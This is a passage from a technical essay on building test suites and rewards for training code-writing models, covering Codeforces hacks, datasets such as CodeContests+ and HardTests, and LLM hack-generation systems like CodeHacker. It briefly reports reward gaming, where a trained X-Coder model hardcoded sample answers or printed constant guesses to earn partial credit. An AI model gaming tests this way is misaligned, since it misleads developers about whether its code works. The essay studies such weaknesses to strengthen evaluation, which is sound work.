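| SPFA, or quicksort in old versions of Java | Only if somebody adds the known construction |
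| String hash modulo 2^64 | Only if somebody adds a Thue-Morse string |
| Fixed hash base or random seed | No, unless somebody attacks that particular value |

The constructions in the fourth and fifth rows can be reused against later programs, but a test that targets one fixed base or seed mostly can't. The reusable constructions are therefore more valuable for test-based rewards.

The frequency of each class is harder to establish. Hort and Moonen counted about a million hack attempts on Codeforces, of which 31.4% produced a wrong answer and 9.1% exceeded the time limit, so wrong answers make up about three quarters of the successful hacks. Their figures don't show how many of the hacked programs a better generator would have caught. Finding out would require running such a generator on those programs.

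Random tests are still useful alongside designed ones. For problems without a reference solution, He et al. tried a suite of ten small edge cases and one maximum-size input. On 165 AtCoder problems, the suite accepted 17.7% of the wrong programs. AceCoder, a method in which a language model writes up to 20 complete tests, accepted 32.5%.

### Training with the stronger tests

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two ways. The first was rejection sampling. They had the model write five programs for each problem and ran the programs on the HardTests tests. They kept 4,989 problems on which at least one program passed and at least one failed, and fine-tuned three copies of the model. One copy learned from a passing attempt at each problem, one from a failing attempt, and one from an attempt chosen at random.

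For reinforcement learning, they trained one copy with TACO's tests and another with HardTests on the same roughly 5,000 problems. They evaluated all the models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@10 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
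|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning on failing attempts | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning on random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning on passing attempts | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered pass@1 in every case, even when the training data was passing attempts, and random attempts lowered it more than failing ones. The tests may have sorted the attempts well, but something else must also have affected pass@1.

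The reinforcement-learning result is more encouraging. After training with HardTests, the model solved 68 of the 105 problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 60 after training with TACO's tests and 59 before training. Training with HardTests raised pass@1 by less than one point. He and colleagues report one run per test suite and used the checkpoint with the best validation reward from the first 100 steps. With 105 problems, chance could account for much of the eight-problem difference between the test suites.

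Even if the difference is real, the hacking inputs may not be the cause. TACO's tests reject about a fifth or more of correct programs, partly because they compare outputs as plain text. One correct program for an AtCoder division problem failed only because it printed more decimal places than the expected answer. Training with TACO therefore leaves many correct programs unrewarded, and HardTests' custom checkers fix this with or without HackGen. Isolating the effect of the hacking inputs would require training one model with them and another with the same number of random tests instead.

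## How far training datasets contain hack tests

People have made hundreds of thousands of real hacks on Codeforces, but the large datasets for training code-writing models seem to contain few of them. Some datasets include short hacks collected along with other official tests, while others replaced the official tests. HardTests has hacking inputs, but a language model wrote them.

### Codehacks

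Codehacks consists entirely of hacks, which Hort and Moonen collected through Codeforces' API in November 2024. Of the 1,928 contests they found, 1,647 had hacking attempts, with 1,002,339 attempts in total.

| Outcome of the attempt | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 31.4% |
| Time limit exceeded | 9.1% |
| Runtime error or memory limit exceeded | About 1.6% |
| Hack unsuccessful | 39.2% |
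| Invalid input | 15.4% |
| Other, such as a generator that crashed | 3.2% |

The third figure is what remains of the 42.1% that Hort and Moonen report for all successful attempts. They also report 393,382 successful hacks, which is 39.2% of the attempts. Wrong answers and time-outs alone come to 40.5%, so the percentages and the counts can't both be right. If the percentages and the total are right, the count of successes is about 28,600 too low.

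The API caused a much larger loss because it replaces part of a long input with "...". Hort and Moonen couldn't reconstruct these inputs, so they dropped 104,765 successful hacks, or 27% of the total. That left 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems.

This removed the large inputs that worst-case attacks need. Hort and Moonen point out that making a program exceed the time limit often takes as many lines of input as the problem allows. They don't give the verdicts of the dropped hacks, but by their percentages there were only about 91,000 time-limit hacks before the removal, so at least roughly 13,000 of the dropped hacks must have caused some other failure.

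The remaining hacks average 52 per problem, with more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) found that hackers often submit identical inputs against different programs, so there may be far fewer distinct tests.

Codehacks also lacks most of the programs that its hacks targeted. Codeforces' robots.txt file lists the source code of submissions among the pages that automated visitors should not access, so Hort and Moonen looked for the programs in Code4Bench, a 2018 dataset of 3.4 million Codeforces submissions. They found 2,196, fewer than one for every 130 hacks, and none can be from a contest held after 2018.

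### Scraped tests in CodeContests and TACO

CodeContests came out in 2022 with AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving contest problems. Li, Choi and colleagues (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022) copied the hidden tests that Codeforces shows on its result pages after a contest. A hack that the organisers had added to the system tests could therefore enter CodeContests, without a label to distinguish it from the setters' own tests.

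Only short hacks could get in. Codeforces doesn't show a test in full if it is longer than about 400 characters, according to Li and colleagues. That is enough for a few well-chosen values but not for a test that depends on size:

| Targeted test | Approximate length in characters | Shown in full? |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers that share a 32-bit key | 15 | Yes |
| The 11 jobs that break "fewest overlaps first" | 50 | Yes |
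| Two 180-letter strings that break a double hash with known bases | 360 | Just |
| A Thue-Morse string that breaks any hash modulo 2^64 | 2,048 | No |
| 20,753 keys that share a bucket in GCC's hash table | 200,000 | No |
| The chain-and-hub graph that slows SPFA | Over a million | No |

Even a small counterexample is lost if the hacker packs it into a large file. djm03178's hacks on problem B each contained 1,000 small cases, so the site would have truncated them.

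The same limit affects anyone who copies official tests from the result pages. That includes the makers of other Codeforces datasets, such as the one from Open-R1, a project by the AI company Hugging Face.

The CodeContests training set has 13,328 problems, with an average of 14.8 hidden tests each. To get more tests, Li and colleagues randomly altered existing inputs by flipping bits, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or changing characters. They kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it.

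This check protects against bad tests, but it also tends to discard the inputs that would work best as hacks. Suppose 5% of the accepted programs for a problem share a mistake that the judge missed, and an altered input exposes it. If the 30 solutions are a random sample of accepted programs, there is about a 21% chance (0.95^30) that none of them has the mistake and the input is kept. Otherwise, their outputs disagree and the input is discarded.

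Li and colleagues measured the effect of the added tests by examining 50 programs by hand. A small version of their model wrote each program for a different problem, and each passed all the tests for its problem. With only the original tests, 62% of programs that passed were wrong, and 88% were wrong or too slow. With the added tests, and after removing problems with too few tests, these figures fell to 4% and 46%.

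The added tests therefore caught most wrong answers, but about 42% of the accepted programs still gave correct answers too slowly. This is expected when tests are made by randomly changing short inputs, since changing a few values doesn't turn a list of ten numbers into a list of 100,000. The 4% is only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be above 10%.

These estimates come from the validation problems, which have 190 generated tests on average. The training problems, which provide the rewards, have only 79 on average, and Li and colleagues didn't remove the ones with too few tests. False acceptances are probably more common among the training problems.

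Developers still use CodeContests. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on about 12,200 of its problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), which rewards programs for speed as well as correctness, criticises the original tests as too small to time programs reliably and too weak to establish correctness.

TACO is larger, with about 26,400 problems. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that part of it comes from CodeContests and from APPS, an earlier dataset with tests copied from contest sites. If TACO kept those tests, it could have inherited some short hacks. Wang and colleagues, however, list its tests as the direct output of a language model, and point out that this method produces only small inputs because a model can't write out a graph with a million nodes. In either case, TACO is unlikely to contain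 many hacks that cause time-outs.

### Replacing the official tests

Wang and colleagues discarded every original test, including any hacks, when they made CodeContests+. For each of 11,690 problems, a language model reads the statement, predicts the mistakes contestants might make, and writes a generator with about 20 commands for different sizes and special cases. Since the model writes a program instead of the input itself, the tests can be as large as the problem allows. The model doesn't see any wrong submissions, so it can target only the mistakes it predicts.

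Running each command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each five times with different random seeds gives 98. The extra runs help catch a mistake only if at least one of the commands can expose it.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two datasets in training. They used reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, once with CodeContests and once with the part of CodeContests+ where the tests had true positive and true negative rates of at least 90%. They then measured pass@1 on LiveCodeBench:

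| Training tests | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% |

The gains are modest and may come mostly from removing CodeContests' illegal tests and adding proper checkers, which would have improved the reward considerably even if the tests caught no more wrong programs than before.

Several datasets from 2026 also rely on generated tests. *PaCoRe* (2026) describes training data with about 5,000 Codeforces problems and a test-generation method modelled on CodeContests+. Its developers ran the new tests on correct and incorrect submissions. They found that rewarding a program for the share of tests it passed worked much better than all-or-nothing rewards.

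A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed makes a single hack less important. If a suite has 99 ordinary tests and one hack, a program that fails only the hack gets 0.99, instead of the 0 it would get if it had to pass every test. It still scores below a correct program, but if no attempt in the group is correct, training will probably reinforce it.

*X-Coder* (2026) uses the same sort of reward with entirely synthetic problems, solutions and tests. Nobody has competed on these problems, so there are no contestants' hacks to collect. About 5.27% of the tests have a wrong expected answer. If these errors were independent, a correct program would pass a suite of 20 tests only about 34% of the time, which would make an all-or-nothing reward very unreliable.

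In August 2026, *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* introduced RobustTests. This dataset uses faulty programs to produce about 200 tests per problem, because its developers found the CodeContests+ tests too similar to one another. Many of those tests do differ only in their random seed. RobustTests, like CodeHackerBench, contains targeted tests, but they are generated by software rather than by rival contestants.

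### Hacks and expert tests in benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues found a way to use real hacks without the programs they targeted. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, measures how well language models translate 581 Codeforces problems into formal specifications rather than programs. A formal specification states exactly which inputs are legal and which outputs are right, so that software can prove whether a program meets it.

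Agarwal and colleagues collected about 10,000 problems from contests up to December 2025, with their official tests and hacks. They used each hack according to what happened on Codeforces:

- If the validator rejected the input, the specification should reject it too.
- If the input was legal but the target program's output was wrong, the specification should accept the input and reject the output.
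- If the output was right, the specification should accept both.

Suppose the task is to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from 0. The right answer is 1. A careless specification might only require that the number at the chosen position is 20, so it would also accept 3. A hacked program's recorded output of 3 exposes this mistake, even without the program's code.

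The benchmark has an average of 55 wrong outputs per problem, mostly from hacks. When Agarwal and colleagues checked only whether specifications accepted legal inputs and correct outputs, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 76.6% of the tasks. When they also required specifications to reject illegal inputs and wrong outputs, its score fell to 57.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 82.4% to 77.8%.

These drops show that recorded failures are valuable for checking specifications, but not how many wrong programs the hacks would catch that the official tests miss, because a test suite for programs needs only inputs and a way to judge the outputs. A hack that made its target time out provides no wrong output. Agarwal and colleagues also had to discard inputs that Codeforces had cut short, so their benchmark lacks them, as Codehacks does. Its problems are fairly easy, with a median difficulty of 1200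 on a scale from 800 to 3500, partly because they kept only problems with at least five usable tests of each kind.

*AetherCode* (2025) describes a benchmark that includes handwritten hack tests. Its 456 problems come from the ICPC, national olympiads and similar contests, which usually have no hacking. The makers collected over 30,000 human solutions, including at least 20 wrong ones per problem. They generated tests with the CodeContests+ method, then recruited 67 experts to write tests against the wrong programs that still passed. A smaller team of experienced problem setters, each with at least three ICPC gold medals, reviewed every suite.

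The finished tests accept all the correct programs in the collection and reject all the wrong ones, but the experts wrote tests until those same programs failed, so this is weak evidence that the tests would catch other wrong programs. Even if a finished suite had caught all of 20 new wrong programs, its true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 14%. The review should help with mistakes missing from the collection. AetherCode probably comes closest to a suite built from hacks, but it is meant for evaluation, and hiring experts for 12,000 training problems would cost far more.

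| Dataset | Source of the tests | Contestants' hacks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codehacks | Codeforces API | 288,617 | Long inputs and most target programs |
| CodeContests | Result pages, plus random changes | Possibly some short ones | Long inputs |
| TACO | A language model, perhaps with older datasets' tests | Possibly a few inherited ones | Large inputs |
| CodeContests+ | Model-written generators | None | Mistakes the model didn't predict |
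| RobustTests | Software working from faulty programs | None reported | Mistakes not found in those programs |
| X-Coder | Synthetic | None | Some wrong expected answers |
| Verus-SpecBench | Official tests and hacks | Many per problem | Long inputs; tests specifications only |
| AetherCode | Generators and experts, some official tests | None reported | Small number of problems |

### Why a copied hack can stop working

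Even if a dataset builder obtains a full hack with the correct expected output, the hack may not catch the mistake it originally caught, because it works against a program running in a particular environment.

Tests against GCC's hash tables and Java's sort depend on the compiler or library version, which may differ from the one the hack targeted. A hack that predicts a clock-based seed soon stops working because the seed changes with time.

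A hack's usefulness also depends on the programming language. Many hacks on C++ programs make a number too large for its type. Python integers grow as needed, so the same input does no harm if the model being trained writes Python. Python programs have their own weaknesses, such as slow loops and dictionaries with predictable hashing, but a collection of hacks against C++ will rarely target them.

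Time-limit hacks also depend on the speed of the machine. Suppose a slow program takes 3 seconds on a hack and the limit is 2 seconds. On a training server that runs twice as fast, the program finishes in 1.5 seconds and earns the full reward. It also passes if the builder doubles the limit to protect correct programs from a busy server, which is a reasonable precaution because HardTests rejected a correct program that ran too slowly on its makers' machines. Hacks that exceed the limit by a wider margin are more reliable. The test that made a G++20 hash table take 11.7 seconds would still push it past a doubled limit on a machine twice as fast.

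A hack that has stopped working doesn't make correct programs fail, but it does make the suite look stronger than it is if a builder judges the suite by its number of hacks. A builder can check a hack by running its target program on it in the new environment to see whether the program still fails. This requires the target programs, which *CodeHacker* notes aren't available through public APIs. With Codehacks, a builder could check only the hacks against the 2,196 programs that Hort and Moonen found.

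A dataset builder can partly get around this by writing new programs with the same mistake. Doing so is easy for 32-bit keys or an unprotected hash table, because the builder can often tell from the input what the hacker was attacking. It is much harder when the hacker found an error in one contestant's complicated reasoning.

### Submitting to the live judge

These losses don't occur if Codeforces runs the program itself. Quan and colleagues built CodeElo around a bot that submits models' programs to the site and reads the verdicts, so they never need to see the tests. The judge uses its full test suite, including long inputs and any hacks the organisers have added, and its own checkers, compilers and time limits.

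Quan and colleagues say that submitting programs to the live Codeforces judge achieves "zero false positives", meaning that it never accepts a wrong program. That is true only if the official verdict defines correctness, since uphacks show that Codeforces sometimes accepts wrong programs. Its tests are still better than those in any of the copied datasets.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark with 584 Codeforces problems, uses the same approach, according to *AetherCode*. *AetherCode* objects that Codeforces forbids crawlers on its judging interface and limits how often users can submit. Permission is sometimes possible, since Li and colleagues thank MikeMirzayanov for letting them evaluate AlphaCode on the site.

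Evaluation needs far fewer submissions than training. Quan and colleagues used 387 problems and allowed eight attempts at each, so each model needed at most 3,096 submissions. One pass through 12,200 training problems with eight attempts at each would need 97,600. At one submission a minute, that would take about 68 days, and training would have to wait for the verdicts. It would also put a heavy load on a judge meant for human contestants.

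AI developers can run that many programs on their own machines. Wang and colleagues ran programs more than 300 million times on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores to check the tests in CodeContests and CodeContests+, though they could use only the tests available to them.

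## Language models that write hacks, and training on the results

A developer who can't get contestants' hacks can ask a language model to write new ones. The model is given the problem and one wrong program, and looks for an input that makes the program fail. The models that wrote tests for HardTests and CodeContests+ weren't given contestants' wrong programs, so they could only write tests for mistakes they predicted.

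### Testing a problem and breaking a program

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 with 200 wrong submissions for each. It has two tasks. In the first, a model is given only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs. Its score is the share of wrong submissions that fail on at least one of those inputs. The second task imitates a hack. The model is also given one wrong submission and must make it fail with a single input.

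| | One test, program hidden | Twenty tests, program hidden | One test, program shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 90.9% | 34.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 82.6% | 41.6% |

The experts did far better when they could read the program, but 16 of the 19 models did worse. The second task uses a selected sample of the submissions, so harder targets may explain part of the drop. Even so, the experts' scores suggest that the programs contain a lot of useful information and that these models used little of it. (The experts' figures come from two people, with ratings of 2080 and 2237, who worked on 20 problems.)

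Qwen3-32B, the best model at breaking programs, broke 52.2% of those that had given a wrong answer, but only 21.2% of those that had exceeded the time limit. No model broke more than 27.7% of the slow programs.

Qwen3-32B's 20 general tests exposed nearly all the targets in TestCase-Eval. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that such tests miss. They chose 403 problems from Codeforces contests of 2024 and early 2025, and for each problem one submission that gave a wrong answer. They strongly preferred submissions that had passed all the setters' tests but failed on a hack, followed by those that had passed many tests before failing.

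They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a random test generator for each problem without showing it the wrong program, and ran each generator for up to a minute. The generated tests broke only 58 of the 403 programs (14%), which they dropped. They also removed 21 programs that contained a deliberate mistake, like the ones Zaoly found. The remaining 324 form a benchmark called REFUTE.

A model taking the test writes a short program that prints the input, which lets it produce large inputs. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, broke 8.6% of the programs, and 9.3% when its prompt included the correct solution. DeepSeek-R1 also broke 8.6% when it could run code up to ten times before answering. On the programs that contestants had hacked, the two models succeeded about 4% of the time on average.

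Sinha and colleagues estimated from o3-mini's Codeforces rating that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems. They concluded that breaking a wrong program can be harder for a model than solving the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because they chose programs that were hard to break without also choosing problems that were hard to solve.

DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model using a better method, got the highest score, breaking 15.1% of the programs. It read each incorrect program and wrote a random generator suited to it, and a script ran the generator until the program's output differed from the correct solution's. When DeepSeek-V3 had to replace the correct solution with a slow one it wrote itself, its score fell to 4.0%. Across the models, 35% of these searches stopped at an input that didn't break the program, mostly because the slow solution was itself wrong.

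### How CodeHacker prepares and makes an attack

*CodeHacker* describes a system that judges hacks much as Codeforces does, with a validator and a reference solution for every problem, so the model never has to supply the expected output.

Since a faulty validator or checker could make a bad hack look successful, the system tests both before it attacks any program. A language model writes an illegal input that the validator might accept and a legal one that it might reject. If the validator wrongly classifies either input, the model rewrites the validator with these examples in its prompt. The process ends after a set number of consecutive rounds without an error.

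Some CodeContests+ validators rejected valid inputs, and others accepted invalid ones. One problem allows memory blocks of size 2^b with b from 0 to 29, but its validator required b to be at least 1, so it would have rejected any test containing a block of size 1. Another problem allows at most 100,000 pairs of friends among up to 2,000 people, but its validator allowed every possible pair, almost 2 million. A correct program designed for 100,000 pairs could exceed the time limit on such an input, and a hacker would receive credit for breaking it.

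The system tests the checker in the same way, looking for a wrong output that the checker accepts or a right output that it rejects. For a problem about splitting a phone number into groups, the old checker deleted all spaces before reading the answer, so it would have accepted answers with illegal spaces. To reduce the risk that the model is mistaken about which output is right, it uses only small inputs and explains its calculation, and a second model reviews the result. For fewer than 5% of problems, mostly hard ones, human experts had to write or repair these tools.

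The attack starts with a code analyst, a language model that can run the target program on small inputs and use Python for calculations. The example in its prompt is a program that adds the squares from 1 to N in 32-bit integers. The analyst first calculates the sum for N = 1,000,000, which is about 3.3 × 10^17, well above the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 × 10^9. It then runs the program with N = 3, gets the correct answer of 14, and reports an overflow on large inputs.

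Three generators then produce inputs:

- The targeted generator receives the program and the analyst's report. It writes C++ code that prints an input, and can revise it over up to five rounds.
- The stress-test generator writes random inputs, mostly close to the maximum size. Its prompt contains only the problem, so it makes random tests, which count as hacks if they break the program.
- The anti-hash generator reads the base, modulus and alphabet of a polynomial hash from the source code. It finds colliding strings by lattice reduction or a birthday attack, and passes them to the targeted generator to build into a legal input.

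One successful hack targeted a program that failed on only three inputs. The task is to write N as the sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. The program always used 6, 10 and 14, with N − 30 as the fourth number. This repeats a number when N is 36, 40 or 44, so the system submitted those three values. A generator drawing N uniformly from 1 to 200,000 would hit one of them about once in 67,000 tries. A suite that includes every N up to 100 would also catch the mistake, without anyone reading the program.

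### Success rates

The developers ran the system on wrong submissions that the CodeContests+ tests had accepted. The table gives the share of these submissions that the system broke with each language model.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 23.76% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40% | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.37% | 20.06% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash-Preview | 35.65% | – |
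| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 10.00% |

Qwen3-32B broke 43.8% of the programs in TestCase-Eval with one attempt and no tools. Here it had tools and repeated attempts but broke only 23.6%, presumably because every target had already passed a suite of tests. Success rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developers chose the targets. These models all date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

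*CodeHacker* tested three models both with and without reasoning, and it made a large difference for all three. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 2.7 times as many programs with reasoning as without. *CodeHacker* takes this to mean that hacking requires reasoning about the program and can't rely on remembered test patterns, which seems right.

The developers also tested the system on GPT-5-Mini with one part removed at a time. The success rate fell from 51.40% to 46.60% without the rounds of revision, to 49.86% without the analyst, to 50.12% without the stress tests, and to 51.00% without the anti-hash generator. That generator applied to about 0.4% of submissions and broke all of them. Removing it lowered the success rate by the same 0.4 points, so the rest of the system seems to have broken almost none of these programs.

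The experiment doesn't include a version of the system that never sees the target program. Without the analyst, the targeted generator still has the source code in its prompt. The ablation therefore can't show how many of the hacks the system would have found by putting the same effort into testing the problem in general.

### What the stronger test suite catches

Adding the hacks to CodeContests+ produced a suite called CodeContests++. The developers compared it with older suites on 2,000 problems, using their corrected tools for every suite. Half were special-judge problems, which need a custom checker because several answers can be right, and half were traditional problems with one right answer.

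| Suite | True positive rate, traditional | True negative rate, traditional | True positive rate, special judge | True negative rate, special judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 98.96% | 76.33% | 84.73% | 77.69% |
| HardTests | 98.33% | 79.25% | 86.56% | 75.37% |
| TACO | 96.46% | 83.70% | 82.67% | 85.48% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.02% | 85.72% | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| CodeContests++ | 95.86% | 96.31% | 96.38% | 96.05% |

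On the special-judge problems, the hacks raised the true negative rate from 84.04% to 96.05%, so the suite accepted about three quarters fewer wrong programs. But the system wrote the hacks to break the programs that the suite had wrongly accepted, and the new rate counts the same submissions. The rise therefore shows only that the hacks broke most of their targets. *CodeHacker* reports no results on held-out submissions, so it's unclear how well the suite would catch wrong programs that the system had never seen. A fairer test would be to write hacks against half of the wrong submissions for each problem, then compare those hacks with an equal number of ordinary tests on the other half.

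Some indirect evidence comes from CodeHackerBench, a benchmark the developers built using the hacks and about 6,000 pairs of a problem and a wrong submission. They had several language models solve its problems, and compared the success rates before and after adding the hacks to the tests. DeepSeek V3.2's pass@1 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B's, without reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. The hacks rejected about 2% of DeepSeek's solutions that had passed the old tests, and about 7% of Qwen's. None of the hacks were written for these solutions, so some hacks do catch mistakes in new programs. Every program is new in training, so these modest figures are more relevant there than the 96%. Ordinary extra tests might have caught some of the same solutions.

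*CodeHacker* also argues that its true positive rate fell slightly because the hacks expose programs that the original judge had wrongly accepted. On the special-judge problems, the hacks lowered this rate from 96.62% to 96.38%, rejecting about one in 400 of the supposedly correct programs. The small number is reassuring, and some of these programs may indeed be wrong. But the paper reports no check of them, and some may have failed because they ran more slowly on the developers' machines than on Codeforces.

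The argument can't explain the larger differences in the table. On traditional problems, CodeContests accepted nearly 99% of the correct programs and CodeContests++ about 96%, but almost all of that drop had already appeared in CodeContests+, before anyone added a hack. A low true positive rate isn't in itself a sign of quality either. TACO had the lowest rate on special-judge problems, where it rejected 17% of the correct programs, but it isn't the most rigorous suite for them.

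The developers had experts check a random sample of 600 hacks. All of them were legal and made their target fail, so the true error rate is probably below 0.5%.

### Training a model on the hacks

The developers then trained Qwen3-4B, the same small model that the HardTests experiment used, with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The developers trained one copy with the CodeContests+ tests and another with the CodeContests++ tests. Both copies trained on Codeforces problems and were evaluated on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, so the training and evaluation problems came from different sources.

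*CodeHacker* reports the results as percentages for three levels of difficulty. These percentages fit sets of 67 easy, 68 medium and 152 hard problems, which gives the following numbers of problems solved:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 287 at pass@1 | All 287 at pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 | 153 |
| With CodeContests+ | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 | 157 |
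| With CodeContests++ | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 | 163 |

The model trained with hacks solved eight more problems at the first attempt than the one trained without them, and six more within five attempts. Differences this small could be due to chance. Suppose only one of the two models solved each of 40 problems, with one model solving 24 and the other 16. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The developers report no repeated training runs with different random seeds, which would show how much the results vary between runs.

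Like the HardTests experiment, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hacks. CodeContests++ has more tests than CodeContests+ and, as far as the description shows, better validators and checkers. Either difference could have improved the reward. A third copy of the model, trained with the improved tools and the same number of ordinary tests, would have helped separate these effects.

*CodeHacker* suggests that hacks act as "dense reward signals", which usually means that a model gets useful feedback on many of its attempts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, however, hacks make rewards sparser, because they can only turn some rewards of 1 into 0. This can still help, because the remaining rewards are more reliable, but on hard problems more groups of attempts will get no reward.

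### What one failed hack costs

Under a fraction-passed reward, a program that fails one hack among 100 tests loses only 1% of the reward, instead of all of it.

The 1% can matter more than it seems, because training compares attempts at the same problem. The next table applies the formula A = (R − mean) / std to three groups of eight attempts. "Poor" attempts pass 30 of the 100 tests.

| Group | Type of attempt | A, fraction passed | A, all-or-nothing |
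|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 4 fail only the hack | Correct | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| | Fails only the hack | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 correct, 1 fails only the hack, 6 poor | Correct | +1.75 | +2.65 |
| | Fails only the hack | +1.72 | −0.38 |
| | Poor | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| 1 fails only the hack, 7 poor | Fails only the hack | +2.65 | 0 |
| | Poor | −0.38 | 0 |

In the first group, the rewards are either 1 or 0.99, so the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it makes the difference as large as under an all-or-nothing reward. A training method that skips this division would leave the difference at 1%. In the second group, the poor attempts spread the rewards out, so the hack makes almost no difference and training reinforces the wrong program nearly as much as the correct one. In the third group, the fraction-passed reward strongly reinforces the wrong program because it is the best attempt, while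 the all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

The better reward therefore depends on how often the model already solves the problem. A model that rarely succeeds needs partial credit, even if some of it goes to wrong programs. Once the model regularly produces correct programs, an all-or-nothing reward makes better use of hacks.

*X-Coder* uses a version of the fraction-passed reward. A program that doesn't compile gets −2, and any other gets five times the fraction of tests it passes, so failing one test in 100 lowers the reward from 5 to 4.95. Citing earlier work, the paper justifies this reward as giving more feedback and speeding up learning. *X-Coder* also gave tests with large inputs up to four times the usual weight when picking the best of several candidate solutions, but its reward counts every test equally. Giving hacks extra weight in the reward would be a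 compromise between the two systems.

Partial credit can also reward guessing. In 700 attempts by the trained X-Coder model at benchmark problems, its developers found 56 programs that had the sample answers written into the code and four that printed a constant or made a similar guess. Only one of these 60 programs passed all the hidden tests, and it also contained a correct algorithm. But a program that always prints "no" can pass many tests on a problem where most answers are "no", and a reward based on the fraction of tests passed would give it credit for them.

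### When the expected answer is wrong

An extra test improves the reward only if its expected answer is right. *X-Coder* uses synthetic problems with no trusted reference solution, so it ran several model-written solutions on each input and took the most common output as correct. To estimate the error rate, it applied this method to 500 real problems with known answers, keeping 20 tests for each. With eight solutions per problem, 5.27% of the expected answers were wrong. That figure may be too low, because with four solutions from the same model, the paper reports an error rate of 5.6% in one table and 10.1% in another, both measured on 500 problems of this kind.

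If such errors were independent across tests, a correct program's chance of passing every test would fall from about a third with 20 tests to less than 1% with 100, so adding tests would make an all-or-nothing reward worse. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed would still average about 0.95 for a correct program.

In practice the errors probably cluster in certain problems. When the developers picked the best of eight solutions for each real problem, it passed 92% of the true tests on average and passed all 20 on 85% of the problems. If failures were independent, it would have passed all 20 on only about 20% of the problems. The expected answers came from the same kind of solutions, so their errors probably cluster too. An all-or-nothing reward would then lose far fewer than two thirds of the problems, though it would lose some completely.

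The developers also checked 150 of their synthetic problems by hand and found wrong expected answers in 12.7% of them. Nearly all of these errors were empty expected outputs on problems that ask for a function instead of a complete program, and the developers now filter out such cases.

*X-Coder* points out that all eight attempts at a problem face the same tests. If an error in a test makes every attempt fail it, they all lose the same amount and A doesn't change, so the error doesn't push the model in the wrong direction. An all-or-nothing reward wouldn't do so either, but every attempt would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

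A wrong expected answer is dangerous when it comes from a common mistake. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, the other four share a mistake that no other test catches, and most of the solutions used in the vote made the same mistake. The correct attempts then fail one test in 100, and the mistaken ones pass them all. Both rewards give the correct attempts an A of −1 and the mistaken ones +1, the reverse of the first group in the table. This is most likely on inputs that make good hacks, because those are cases that many people get wrong. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to find the expected answer for a hack. The error rate of 5.27% doesn't apply to CodeHacker, which takes its expected answers from a reference solution, but its hacks would be much less reliable on problems without one.

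### Should an anti-hash test decide the reward?

Some programs use a sound method and fail only on a test that forces hash collisions. The simplest argument for giving them no reward is that the stated constraints are the only guarantees about a problem's inputs, so a program that fails on a legal input is wrong, however that input was made. The repair is also small. A model can learn to use a balanced search tree instead of a hash table, or to draw its hash base at random, and this will protect many of its later programs from such tests. If some attempts in a group include the repair and others don't, an all-or-nothing reward favours the lines of code that make the repair.

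On the other hand, most programs with this weakness will never receive such an input outside Codeforces, and the USA Computing Olympiad doesn't use anti-hash tests at all. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a program with the right algorithm and a weak hash gets the same 0 as a program with the wrong algorithm. On a hard problem, this may train the model away from the only promising approach it has found. The verdict can also depend on the compiler, so the model may be penalised for a weakness of one version of GCC.

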